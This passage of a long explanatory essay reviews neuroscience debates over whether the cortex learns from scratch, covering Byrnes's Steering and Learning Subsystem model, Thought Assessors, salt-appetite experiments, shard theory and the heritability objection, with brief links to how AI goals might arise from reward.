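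Researchers have tried the idea on computers by using a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones on a short-term memory task and on parity, which means working out whether a count is odd or even. The generated solutions were far more compressed, and some of the connections were less affected by noise. The tasks are simple, but the results show that a short code can specify a working network.

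The arithmetic therefore rules out a complete innate wiring diagram, which none of the three camps believes in. Evolved modules or pretraining remain possible if a short set of rules can produce the useful structure.

Byrnes uses the size of the genome in a narrower argument. The adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, more than half the neurons in the brain. They seem to mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations, so that the neurons after them can pick out the ones that turn out to matter. He thinks granule cells connect to nearby signals at random, because the genome could hardly specify 50 billion cells individually. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of the equivalent cells. If the connections are random, the next neurons must learn what each combination means before they can use it.

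This is a better argument for learning from scratch than the synapse count, because it explains why an innate circuit would not work. Similar cells exist in the hippocampus and in an input layer of many cortical areas. But Byrnes is unsure how random the wiring is in vertebrates, and he claims randomness only within small clusters of cells. Larger-scale innate wiring could still carry useful information past those clusters.

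### One cortex or many

Most of the cortex has three to six layers of cells, and the same general plan recurs in areas that handle vision, speech and movement. The cortical uniformity hypothesis is that all these areas run roughly the same algorithm. If so, they must come to do different things because they receive different inputs and teaching signals. Machine learning provides a precedent, since programmers have trained one type of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots.

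Part of Byrnes's evidence for uniformity is that the three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the six-layered parts. If the two ran unrelated algorithms, the tissue in between should not work. The development of the cortex is also consistent with uniformity. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Overlapping gradients of chemical signals then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the fine detail, such as a separate patch for each of a mouse's whiskers.

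In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues in *Asterisk* that one would expect this if those regions contained many specialised innate circuits, while the cortex needed only a general scaffold for learning.

Byrnes writes that he can't see how a uniform cortex could make sense without learning from scratch. But evolutionary pretraining needs only differences in the initial strength of connections. Comparing the layers and cell types of cortical areas would not reveal these differences, just as comparing the architecture of two artificial networks would not reveal that they had different starting weights. The similarity of cortical areas is therefore much less of a problem for evolutionary pretraining than for the view that each module has its own machinery.

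### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's laboratory tested how much a cortical area depends on its input by rerouting visual signals in newborn ferrets. The researchers diverted nerve fibres from the eye to the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals about sound to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to light. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000) that neurons preferring lines at the same angle were grouped together, much as they are in normal visual cortex.

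These recordings left open whether the ferrets experienced the light as light. Many neuroscientists had assumed that each sensory area produces a fixed kind of sensation, so any activity in auditory cortex would be experienced as sound. According to Georgia State University, Sarah Pallas began a study of the question in Sur's laboratory and Laurie von Melchner completed it. The three published the results in 2000.

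Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes an experiment in which researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go one way after seeing a light with the normal side and the other way after hearing a sound. Then they showed a light that only the rewired side could detect. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone the way they had learned for sounds, but they went the way they had learned for lights.

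The researchers also tested which part of the brain the ferrets were using to see. The animals could still respond to the light after the normal visual relay on the rewired side was destroyed, but they lost most of that ability when the rewired auditory cortex was destroyed, even though they could still respond to sounds. Using the rewired pathway, ferrets could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

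No ancestor of the ferret saw with its auditory cortex, so evolution cannot have prepared that area specifically for vision. The map of line angles must have come from the new input and processes that can operate in either area. This is strong evidence against the view that the visual cortex can process visual input only because the genome gives it special circuitry for vision.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept the results but draw a narrower conclusion. The auditory and visual areas already have similar basic circuits, and detecting a light may need only a general operation that both perform on any input. Sur's team had suggested much the same in their original paper. Nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the fibres had led to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. The task with lights and sounds also didn't require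 the ferrets to use the map of line angles.

Makin and Krakauer think that no part of the cortex, at any age, can take on whatever function an animal needs. They point out that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often recover poorly, although their brains are at their most adaptable. Some children develop normal language after a stroke in the left hemisphere, but they rely on the matching areas on the right, which already play some part in language in most people. Similarly, the visual cortex of people blind from birth can become active when they read Braille or hear complex sounds, but mostly in areas that may respond to several senses in sighted people too.

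This is good evidence that large-scale wiring limits what each area can become. Byrnes's hypothesis allows for such limits because it includes wiring between areas in the innate architecture. An area could be suited to only one job and still have to learn that job from scratch.

### What newborns can do

Within about an hour of birth, newborns turn their eyes and heads further to follow a moving pattern that looks like a face than one with the same features scrambled. By then they have had almost no chance to learn what a face is.

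Supporters of evolved modules can explain newborns' tendency to follow faces by an innate face-recognition system, and supporters of pretraining can explain it by a visual cortex that is already partly tuned to faces. Those who think the cortex learns from scratch need an explanation outside the cortex. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that a crude detector beneath the cortex directs the baby's gaze to faces, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. In their account, the tendency fades in the second month because the cortex begins to take over. *Two subsystems* extends this explanation to speech sounds, which also seem to hold a newborn's attention through the brainstem.

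Byrnes reports that Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023, arguing that at birth the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at all, and that it gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, the movements researchers observe in newborns are mostly controlled by the brainstem.

A baby could learn a good deal from a crude innate detector. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that starts with a built-in ability to detect when one object sets another in motion. Hands usually cause this motion, so the system uses these events to learn what hands look like. If it can also find faces, it can learn to judge where someone is looking by assuming that people tend to look towards hands. The model shows that a complex social skill could develop from two simple cues, but not that babies learn it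 this way.

Studies of older infants provide some of the best-known evidence for innate knowledge. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, raised a screen in front of it, and added a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll, as if they had expected two. Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists attribute such results to "core knowledge", a set of innate systems for reasoning about objects, numbers and other people.

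Byrnes asks three questions about any finding of this kind: whether the behaviour is real, whether the baby could have learned it, and which part of the brain produces it. He doubts, for example, the popular claim that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. He calculates that even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds of experience, and Wynn's babies had had more. That makes learning possible, but showing that it happened would require explaining how a general learning algorithm gets from a few months of sights and sounds to expectations about hidden dolls.

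Some other animals have much less time to learn. A foal can stand and walk within a couple of hours of birth, so much of its ability to walk must be innate. But walking does not depend entirely on the cortex. Physiologists have known since the 1960s that stimulating part of a cat's midbrain will make it walk on a treadmill even with its cortex disconnected. Mice also have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird approaching from above and connects directly to one that makes them run away.

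These examples support Zador's claim that much animal behaviour is innate, but they are also compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch. Byrnes criticises Zador's paper for treating the brain as a whole and never considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ in how much they learn.

### Order before experience

Recent experiments have looked for innate organisation in brain tissue that has had no experience. van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues (2025) recorded from human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, which have no eyes, ears or other senses. According to an earlier version of their paper, *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, they placed slices of organoid on a chip with 26,400 recording sites and measured up to 1,024 of them at a time.

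The neurons fired together in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average across eight organoids, 28 per cent of the neurons fired at least twice in every burst, and these neurons tended to fire in the same order each time. Slices of cortex from newborn mice showed similar sequences. Flat cultures of separated mouse neurons did not, which suggests that the sequences depend on how tissue organises itself as it grows.

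UC Santa Cruz (2025) announced that the finding suggests the brain comes "preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world". The published paper claims only that an architecture established during development constrains the sequences. An organoid has no body and no surroundings, so its activity cannot show that it contains instructions for dealing with either. Byrnes's hypothesis is about whether the first outputs are useful to an animal, and outputs can be orderly without being useful.

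The same researchers cite an older finding that is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view that the hippocampus is one of the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. In the third week after birth, the rodent hippocampus produces firing sequences that resemble those it will later produce when the animal runs along a track. They appear before the animal has any experience of the track, and further experience that week does not improve them. Byrnes could reply that the sequences provide an order for storing any route but contain no information about a particular one. To refute him, researchers would need to show that the early sequences already help the animal find its way.

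### Prediction and reward

Even if the cortex learns from scratch, little of what it learns may come from reward. A baby who received a noticeable reward once a minute would get about 67,000 rewards in four million waking seconds. Over the same period, each eye sends signals along roughly a million nerve fibres, and the baby's brain can compare these signals with its expectations several times a second. This difference in quantity makes it plausible that most of a world model comes from predictive learning, though it doesn't measure how much the baby learns from each source, because much of the visual information is repetitive.

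Prediction alone gives a learner no reason to study one thing over another. Byrnes imagines an AI whose only drive is curiosity, which might find ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Innate signals can prevent this by directing attention and by rewarding some actions over others. A baby who keeps looking at faces gets more practice at predicting expressions, and a baby who enjoys the response to her babbling gets more practice at speech. Reward would then have a large effect on what she knows, even if she learned most of the details from prediction errors.

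### What an engineer would have to copy

If the cortex learns from scratch, an engineer trying to reproduce its abilities would need its learning algorithm, its large-scale wiring and its teaching signals, but not what it has learned. Byrnes expects the algorithm to be fairly simple, because people invented quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing their ancestors dealt with, and he doesn't see how a large collection of special-purpose tricks could have produced it. The wiring may be more complicated, since one study distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. But engineers could take much of it from published neuroscience, and some of it may only speed up learning.

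If the mind consists of evolved modules, a general learning algorithm would reproduce only part of what people do. Engineers would have to work out the modules one at a time or find a training process that produced equivalents. Pinker's answer to the example of quantum mechanics is that people extend evolved ways of thinking about objects, space and causes to new subjects by analogy. On that view, an AI would need those ways of thinking before it could extend them to new subjects.

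If evolution pretrained the brain, engineers would need to find a good starting state as well as a good learning rule. They could produce that state without repeating evolution by starting with random weights and training the system on a large body of data before it learns from its own experience. This extra training would increase the data and computing the system needs.

*Two subsystems* predicts that a brain-like AGI would also need something like the brainstem circuits that turn a baby towards faces and voices, at least early in its training.

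## How innate rewards become particular wants

Byrnes has proposed a model of how the brain gets from innate preferences, such as babies' liking for sweet tastes, to learned wants, such as wanting a particular Swedish cake. The Learning Subsystem is his name for the areas that he thinks learn from scratch, such as the cortex. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives that make up the brain's reward function, such as the one that makes eating rewarding when a person is hungry. Wanting to get out of debt is not an innate drive, because nothing in the hypothalamus represents debt, so the model has to explain how innate drives can lead to such a want.

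In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares the contents of the Steering Subsystem to the part of tax software that attaches extra forms for companies in certain states. Both consist of rules that link specific conditions to specific responses. When the body is short of food, for example, the Steering Subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

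### Two sets of senses

Rules like these need something to detect the condition. The brainstem circuit that makes a mouse run from a diving bird, for example, responds to a dark shape that expands in the upper part of the mouse's field of view. The mouse's visual cortex may learn to recognise diving birds too. But if it learns from scratch, which neurons come to respond to birds depends on what the mouse has seen, so the genome can't specify in advance a connection from those neurons to the ones that control running. It can only connect the running circuit to a detector that is also innate.

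Byrnes argues that each subsystem therefore needs its own sensory processing. Signals from the eye go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Taste signals go to both an area of cortex and the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. In fruit flies, smells reach both the mushroom body, which learns, and a region called the lateral horn. Byrnes thinks an engineer would also duplicate the processing, although the neuroscientist David Linden cites it as an example of clumsy design by evolution. Innate detectors suit dangers that have threatened a species for thousands of generations, whereas only a learned detector could pick out the smell of one tree.

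Byrnes's division resembles the "triune brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan made famous in the 1960s and 1970s, but it doesn't depend on that theory's mistaken history of the brain. The theory held that evolution added a limbic system to a reptilian brain and later put the neocortex on top. In fact, the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes thinks those early animals had a small learning system and a small steering system, and that both have grown since. The learning system grew more in some lineages than in others. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex and most of the striatum, makes up 22 per cent of a frog's brain, 45 per cent of a crocodile's and 87 per cent of a person's.

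In Byrnes's model, neither subsystem is a separate agent with its own aims. The triune brain model also encouraged a different idea, that reason in the new part of the brain struggles against urges from the old part. In Byrnes's model, a hunger striker's hunger and her love of freedom both come from innate drives working through learned ideas, even though she might say that the hunger comes from her body and the love of freedom from her true self.

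### From a thought to a verdict

If the Steering Subsystem can't represent debt, it can't directly evaluate a plan to repay it. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, between the two subsystems. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum. Each predicts one thing the Steering Subsystem might be about to do or detect, such as salivation, goosebumps, a sweet taste or the release of a stress hormone.

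The process starts when the cortex settles on a thought, which could be a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up. What a person senses and knows limits which thoughts are possible. She can imagine a cat on her empty desk, for example, but she can't make herself see one there. The Thought Assessors then turn the thought into a list of predictions, which Byrnes calls a scorecard. The list always has the same entries, however complicated the thought is, so innate circuits can use it.

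The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on. It may respond by releasing hormones or making the heart beat faster. It also assigns the whole thought a value, called its valence. A thought with positive valence grows stronger and can start to control the person's movements and bring up further thoughts. If the valence is negative, the thought fades and the cortex produces another.

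Byrnes gives the example of imagining kittens shivering in the rain. The neurons that represent the kittens also feed into a Thought Assessor that predicts crying. Few people can cry just by deciding to, but some can by thinking of something sad. In the model, this is because people can choose what to think about but not what their Thought Assessors predict.

The Thought Assessors learn by comparing their predictions with what the Steering Subsystem does a moment later. If one predicts salivation and none occurs, it predicts less salivation the next time a similar thought comes up. This is supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct answer after each guess.

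One Thought Assessor predicts the valence itself, and the correct answer it learns from can come from two sources. The Steering Subsystem may override the guess, for example when food reaches the tongue, or it may use the guess as the actual valence. In the second case, the guess also becomes the correct answer for the moment before. Suppose a child has learned that food on the spoon is worth nearly 1. When she next opens the fridge, gets the food out and lifts the spoon, the high guess at the spoon raises the guess for the step before it. Over several meals, the increase spreads back to the fridge. This process is close to temporal-difference learning.

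Byrnes thinks the brain often compares plans by considering them one after another. He imagines a fish swimming left towards its cave when it notices a route to a reef on the right. The thought of going right replaces the thought of going left. If the new thought has lower valence, it fades, and the old plan returns before the fish has done more than twitch. Two such plans can't easily occupy the cortex together because they would use many of the same neurons in different patterns. Adam Johnson and David Redish found some support for the idea that animals consider plans in turn in 2007, when they recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze. The activity represented first one route and then the other, but the recordings don't show that a valence signal chooses between them.

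### How a taste of cake becomes a plan

Byrnes's main example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake with cream and marzipan. He asks readers to suppose he ate his first slice two years ago and has wanted another ever since.

Before that first bite, he had a world model built by a lifetime of predictive learning. It contained cakes, forks, bakeries and himself, so he could form the thought "I am eating prinsesstårta". He might even have said that the cake would be delicious. But his Thought Assessors had never received a correction about this cake, so they predicted only a mild reaction.

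When the cake reached his tongue, taste signals went to his cortex and his medulla. Innate circuits in the brainstem responded to the sugar and fat with a strong, high-valence reaction that depended on how hungry he was. These circuits would have responded to any food with a similar taste and texture, so they didn't need to identify this one as prinsesstårta.

The reaction was much stronger than the Thought Assessors had predicted, which triggered credit assignment, the process of working out what deserves credit for a good or bad result. The Thought Assessors receive signals from the neurons that were active at the time, including those that represented eating prinsesstårta. They strengthened the links from those neurons to their predictions of sweetness, salivation and high valence. From then on, the idea of eating the cake was enough to make them predict high valence.

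The reward signal is therefore a crude signal about taste, with no information about cake, but it can produce a want for cake by changing the connections of neurons that represent cake. The want also depends on what else the person was thinking about at the time. Byrnes suggests that he would probably like the Charles River a little more if he had had his first kiss beside it.

For planning to work, the high guess also has to extend from eating the cake to earlier steps, such as phoning a bakery. Byrnes describes a series of thoughts that feel more and more real, from an idle thought about cake, through a possible plan and a decision to carry it out, to a forkful on its way to his mouth. Since early childhood, his Thought Assessors have had many chances to learn that idle thoughts about good things sometimes lead to plans, and that plans sometimes lead to the things themselves. So when the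 cake becomes attractive, the earlier thoughts become somewhat attractive too. For example, the idle thought might have a valence of 0.1, a workable plan 0.3 and the decision to phone the bakery 0.5. Each step towards the cake raises the valence, so the new thought tends to replace the old one.

In Byrnes's original version, the thoughts in this series differed in how strongly they activated the idea of eating the cake. A reader, Eli Tyre, pointed out that a vivid fantasy of eating cake probably activates that idea more than looking up a cash machine on a map does, even though looking up the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote this part of the model in January 2026. He now says only that something in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell the difference, and that the Thought Assessors learn to use this distinction. Fantasies keep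 some value because they sometimes turn into plans.

Another reader asked why people don't drift from one pleasant thought to another without ever finishing a plan. Byrnes replied that many pleasures are brief. Getting under a warm blanket feels good, for example, but someone already under it soon starts thinking about something else. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how people stick to a plan for months while more attractive thoughts come and go.

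### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The cake example assumes that Byrnes's body is in much the same state each time he thinks about cake. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested what happens when the body changes. Their rats had never been short of salt. Each time a certain metal lever appeared in the cage, the researchers squirted extremely salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats soon learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to remove salt from the rats' bodies. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it, although it had never led to anything they liked.

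*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains why salt is useful for this kind of test. Laboratory animals eat plenty of salt, so experimenters can create a need the animals have never felt. The rats therefore could not have learned from experience that salt tastes good when they lack it.

A stored value that changes only with experience can't explain this. Letting bodily need amplify what the animal has learned isn't enough either, because if the lever's value is −1, multiplying it by any positive number still gives a negative result. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* instead includes the body's current state in the calculation an animal makes when it sees the cue, so the result can change from negative to positive. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates had already suggested in the 1980s that the attraction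 of a learned cue depends on the body's current state, just as food tastes better to someone who is hungry.

A world model alone would not solve the problem either. It could predict that salt would follow the lever, but it would also predict that the salt would be disgusting, based on all previous experience. A sensible planner in an unfamiliar state might become less certain of this and explore, whereas these rats acted as if they already knew they needed salt.

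When the lever appears, one Thought Assessor in Byrnes's model predicts that something bad is coming, and another predicts a salty taste. The Steering Subsystem detects that the body is short of salt. An innate rule makes a salty taste good in that condition, so the Steering Subsystem overrides the first prediction. The model explains the result well, but Byrnes developed it years after the experiment, so the experiment did not test a prediction made in advance.

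*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides more direct evidence that the reward itself changes. It reports recordings from the dopamine neurons of rats that drank a salty solution. Normally the rats licked little and the neurons' activity fell below its usual level. After the rats had lost salt, they licked eagerly, and the neurons responded more strongly than they had to sugar.

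In other experiments, animals do need new experience before they act on a change in what is good for them. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar water and then made some of them ill straight after drinking it. Later they tested whether the rats would still press the lever when it produced nothing. Rats that had tasted the sugar water again since their illness pressed less, while the others that had been ill kept pressing. The illness had made the sugar water unpleasant, but this did not affect the rats' decision to press until they had tasted it again.

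Byrnes tries to reconcile the two kinds of result in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He argues that in rodents, most Thought Assessors matter only for the next few seconds. The salt came right after the lever appeared, so a prediction of salt could affect the verdict. For later outcomes, rodents rely on the learned guess about valence, which changes only with experience.

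He thinks people are more flexible. Someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though she knows she will enjoy it then. Her Steering Subsystem receives a weak prediction of eating and responds to her present nausea. She may order the cake anyway, either because the learned valence is high enough or because she thinks of herself as someone who plans ahead, and that thought has its own valence.

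### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for a reward that depends on the body. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar close to a healthy level. In their theory, the further the body is from those levels, the greater its "drive", D, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

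r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose there is only one need, and D is the square of the distance from the ideal level. If a meal moves a hungry animal from 4 units below the ideal to 3, D falls from 16 to 9, so the reward is 7. The same meal gives a reward of only 1 to an animal that is 1 unit below the ideal. If an animal is already at the ideal level, the meal raises D from 0 to 1, so the reward is −1. Under this formula, salt can therefore be bad for one rat and good for another without any learning.

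Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal seeking these rewards is also keeping its body stable. To see why, one can add up the discounted rewards, where D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it maximizes its return by keeping its later drives as small as possible. If γ were exactly 1, only the final drive would remain in the second term, and it would not matter how long the animal suffered on the way. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this approach to how salt's taste and the body's need for salt together affect dopamine. The theory works best for needs that have an ideal level, which is harder to define for curiosity or social status.

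Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, explains motivation without reward. An animal has built-in expectations about its own condition, such as being warm and fed, and acts to make what it senses match them. It seeks food because starving is improbable under its own model, and therefore "surprising" in a technical sense. Learning reduces surprise by improving the model, and action reduces it by changing the world. This may differ from RL less than it sounds, because an RL agent would prefer the same conditions if its reward for each one were the logarithm of the probability the animal gives it. Evolution would also have to set the built-in expectations, as it sets the reward function in Byrnes's account.

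### How much of Byrnes's model has support

The separate sensory pathways are well-established anatomy, and the salt experiments show that learned cues and bodily needs combine as quickly as the model requires. Dopamine can train predictions in the striatum, and different groups of dopamine neurons carry different signals, so it is plausible that the brain trains many predictors separately. Researchers have also long known that an animal can learn to salivate at a cue for food.

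The number of Thought Assessors, the scorecard, and the claim that one valence signal determines whether the brain keeps any thought, from a twitch to a career plan, are all conjectures. Byrnes says he is describing what he believes, not a consensus in neuroscience, and his account of how people compare thoughts relies partly on introspection. He has no rigorous model of how the cake's attraction spreads to the plan. He cites work by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues (2025) as apparent support for one idea about how the brain distinguishes imagination from reality, but that is only a small part of planning. He is deliberately vague in some places because he would prefer that nobody worked out the details of the cortex's world model until AI safety research has made much more progress.

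The model is detailed about how a reward could make an idea attractive, but much less so about which of the ideas active at the time would get credit for the reward. This gap matters for premise 5, that an AI's goals would come from its reward function and its experience.

### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a different account, the shard theory of human values, in 2022. They similarly assume that most of the brain learns from scratch, that predictive learning builds a world model, and that simple innate circuits supply rewards. But they don't think a person's values have to work through one overall verdict. In their theory, reward strengthens the patterns of thought and action that led to it, which they call shards, and each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

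David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), illustrates this with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens the brain activity of the last few moments. Some of that activity was a response to a bright red disc in front of him, so he becomes more likely to reach for red discs. If crying once brought a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens crying as well, and the two habits can join into a longer sequence. The innate circuits can't identify which activity helped, so Udell suggests that they might strengthen everything that became active in the last 30 seconds. Useless movements would be strengthened too, but they wouldn't lead to reward reliably enough to stay strengthened.

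The baby therefore learns to value many things that tend to go with sugar. As he grows up, some of his shards become sophisticated enough to plan, and they compete and bargain. Udell describes someone who turns down her top-ranked law school because she expects it to make her more selfish, even though it would lead to a well-paid career. She makes the choice while her other values are still strong enough to influence it. Many people avoid heroin for a similar reason, although they know it would produce a huge reward. Turner concludes more broadly from such cases that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal.

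Byrnes can explain the same choices. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says that whether someone takes cocaine depends on whether she finds the thought of taking it appealing when it comes to mind, not on how much reward would follow. Both theories can also explain a drinker who avoids bars all week but can't stop drinking once he is in one. Shard theory says the bar activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. In Byrnes's account, Thought Assessors respond to the whole thought, including the surroundings, so they could give the idea of a drink a higher score in a bar. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to find out whether one common signal approves or rejects thoughts in all these situations, which ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal.

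Udell admits that shard theory has trouble explaining why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. An adult may realise years later that a decision was wrong, without any new reward or punishment, and the innate circuits have no access to this understanding. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares shards to conditioning, the learning of associations between cues and outcomes, and argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who reads that a company uses child labour may immediately stop wanting its shoes, whichever shop sells them, even though she has never had a bad experience with them. Udell thought the theory would probably turn out to be wrong, but that rival accounts of learned values had little support either.

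### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that shard theory is too close to a "blank slate" view of human nature. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. He also cited heritability estimates of about 40 per cent for political values, and evidence that genes influence moral and religious values. Shared family upbringing usually had much less effect than genes.

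Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a particular population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.4 for political values means that 40 per cent of the variation in those values is associated with genetic differences, not that genes determine 40 per cent of anyone's politics. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. If political views have a correlation of 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the simplest method doubles the difference, giving a heritability of 0.4.

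Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, values included. Shard theory allows reward circuits to differ between people, and small differences could lead to large differences in what people learn to value. He cited the domestication of foxes as evidence that such differences exist, because breeders could not have selected for tameness if every fox had inherited the same drives.

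Miller also argued that if genes only set up simple drives at birth, they should matter less with age. The heritability of intelligence instead rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood. But RL can produce this pattern, because an artificial agent acts at random when it begins to learn, whatever its reward function is, and the reward function influences its behaviour more as training continues. Byrnes imagines a girl whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears of them in her sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and ideas, so she is more likely to find the ones that suit her.

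In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes uses the same reasoning to explain why parents have so little lasting effect. A parent might praise a child a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy it. If the child finds defiant thoughts rewarding, she could get that reward thousands of times a day, always at exactly the right moment. Byrnes accepts that some childhood learning lasts, including regional accents and some phobias. A reader added that genes can affect values without affecting drives. For example, a child who inherits a small, weak body has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could become more anxious through ordinary learning.

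The heritability estimates are also in dispute. Sasha Gusev, a leading critic of twin studies, notes in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* that these studies count some interactions between genes and family environment as heritability. For example, strict parenting might make some children obedient and others rebellious, depending on their genes. Identical twins would tend to react alike, so the effect would look genetic even though it also depended on the parents. The true figures could therefore be lower, but shard theory and Byrnes's model are compatible with either high or low figures.

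Miller's deeper disagreement is about how much evolution could have built in. Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because each person learns the concept of death and stores it in different neurons. Miller objected that genes build hearts and lungs without access to a finished one, so he saw no reason they couldn't build complex values too. Pope answered that genes can influence complex values, but only in ways that don't require the genome to locate a learned concept. Thought Assessors would be one such way, since the genome specifies what each one predicts and experience determines which concepts it uses to make the prediction.

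This leaves open how complicated the innate part is. Miller expects a rich set of evolved adaptations, for example for choosing mates and detecting cheats, while Pope and Turner describe the reward circuits as crude. Byrnes rejects the word "crude" and guesses that describing the circuits would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Twin studies can't settle the question, because a few drives that vary in strength could produce the same correlations as many specialised ones.

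## Where concern for other people comes from

Innate circuits in the brainstem can detect the sugar and fat in a cake, but no sense organ responds to friendship or disgrace. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would almost certainly feel ashamed, and in Byrnes's model much of the shame comes from a negative reward sent by the Steering Subsystem. But nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents "scientist" or "admiration". His cortex learned these ideas, and the genome could not specify in advance which neurons would hold them.

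This difficulty is a case of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how a thinking system connects its abstract symbols to the things they stand for. For rewards, the problem is how an innate rule can respond to a learned idea. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares the contents of the cortex to a vast table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genome can help a little by setting the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which determines roughly which areas deal with sound and which with vision. But this is far too coarse to distinguish hearing from Jun that Xiu finds you cute from hearing that Fang does, two very different thoughts that consist of much the same kinds of data.

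### What the genome can reach

Turner made a general argument from this difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He begins with engineers who want an AI to value trees and plan to write a program that counts the trees in the AI's world model. Before training, they can't predict which parts of the model will represent trees, so they can't write the program. Turner argues that the genome is in the same position and can't specify a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about her family, about cheating on her partner, or about a person of higher status. It could specify a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places.

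Learned ideas might also end up in predictable places in the brain, if everyone learns to see edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual location for the idea of a person would miss it in their brains, so that circuit can't explain why they care about others. Makin and Krakauer question how far the cortex of blind people reorganises, which weakens Turner's reply.

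Turner originally estimated a less than 4 per cent chance that evolution had found some way to detect thoughts about people. He then gave the broader possibility, that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, a chance of about 8 per cent, which he later lowered to 3 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show that he thought the idea was implausible and had not proved it false.

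Readers of the essay suggested less direct routes. One pointed to imprinting, in which a young bird learns to follow its parent. A crude innate detector only has to pick out the parent at the right stage of development, and a learned circuit can then take over. Another reader argued that evolution had built circuits to regulate bodily states such as hunger before animals had anything like a cortex, and could define many goals in terms of those states. In both cases, an innate rule influences learned ideas without the genome having to specify where those ideas are in the brain. Byrnes's proposal combines the two, using innate detectors to find people and bodily signals to work out what they feel.

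### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes proposes that the brainstem has innate detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking. Any of them can switch on a signal he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). He is confident about this part because almost all animals have innate behaviours that they direct only at their own species, such as mating and parenting. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the signal from activity in the cortex. After that, thinking about an absent friend can switch it on, just as hearing that a spider is behind you can make your heart race.

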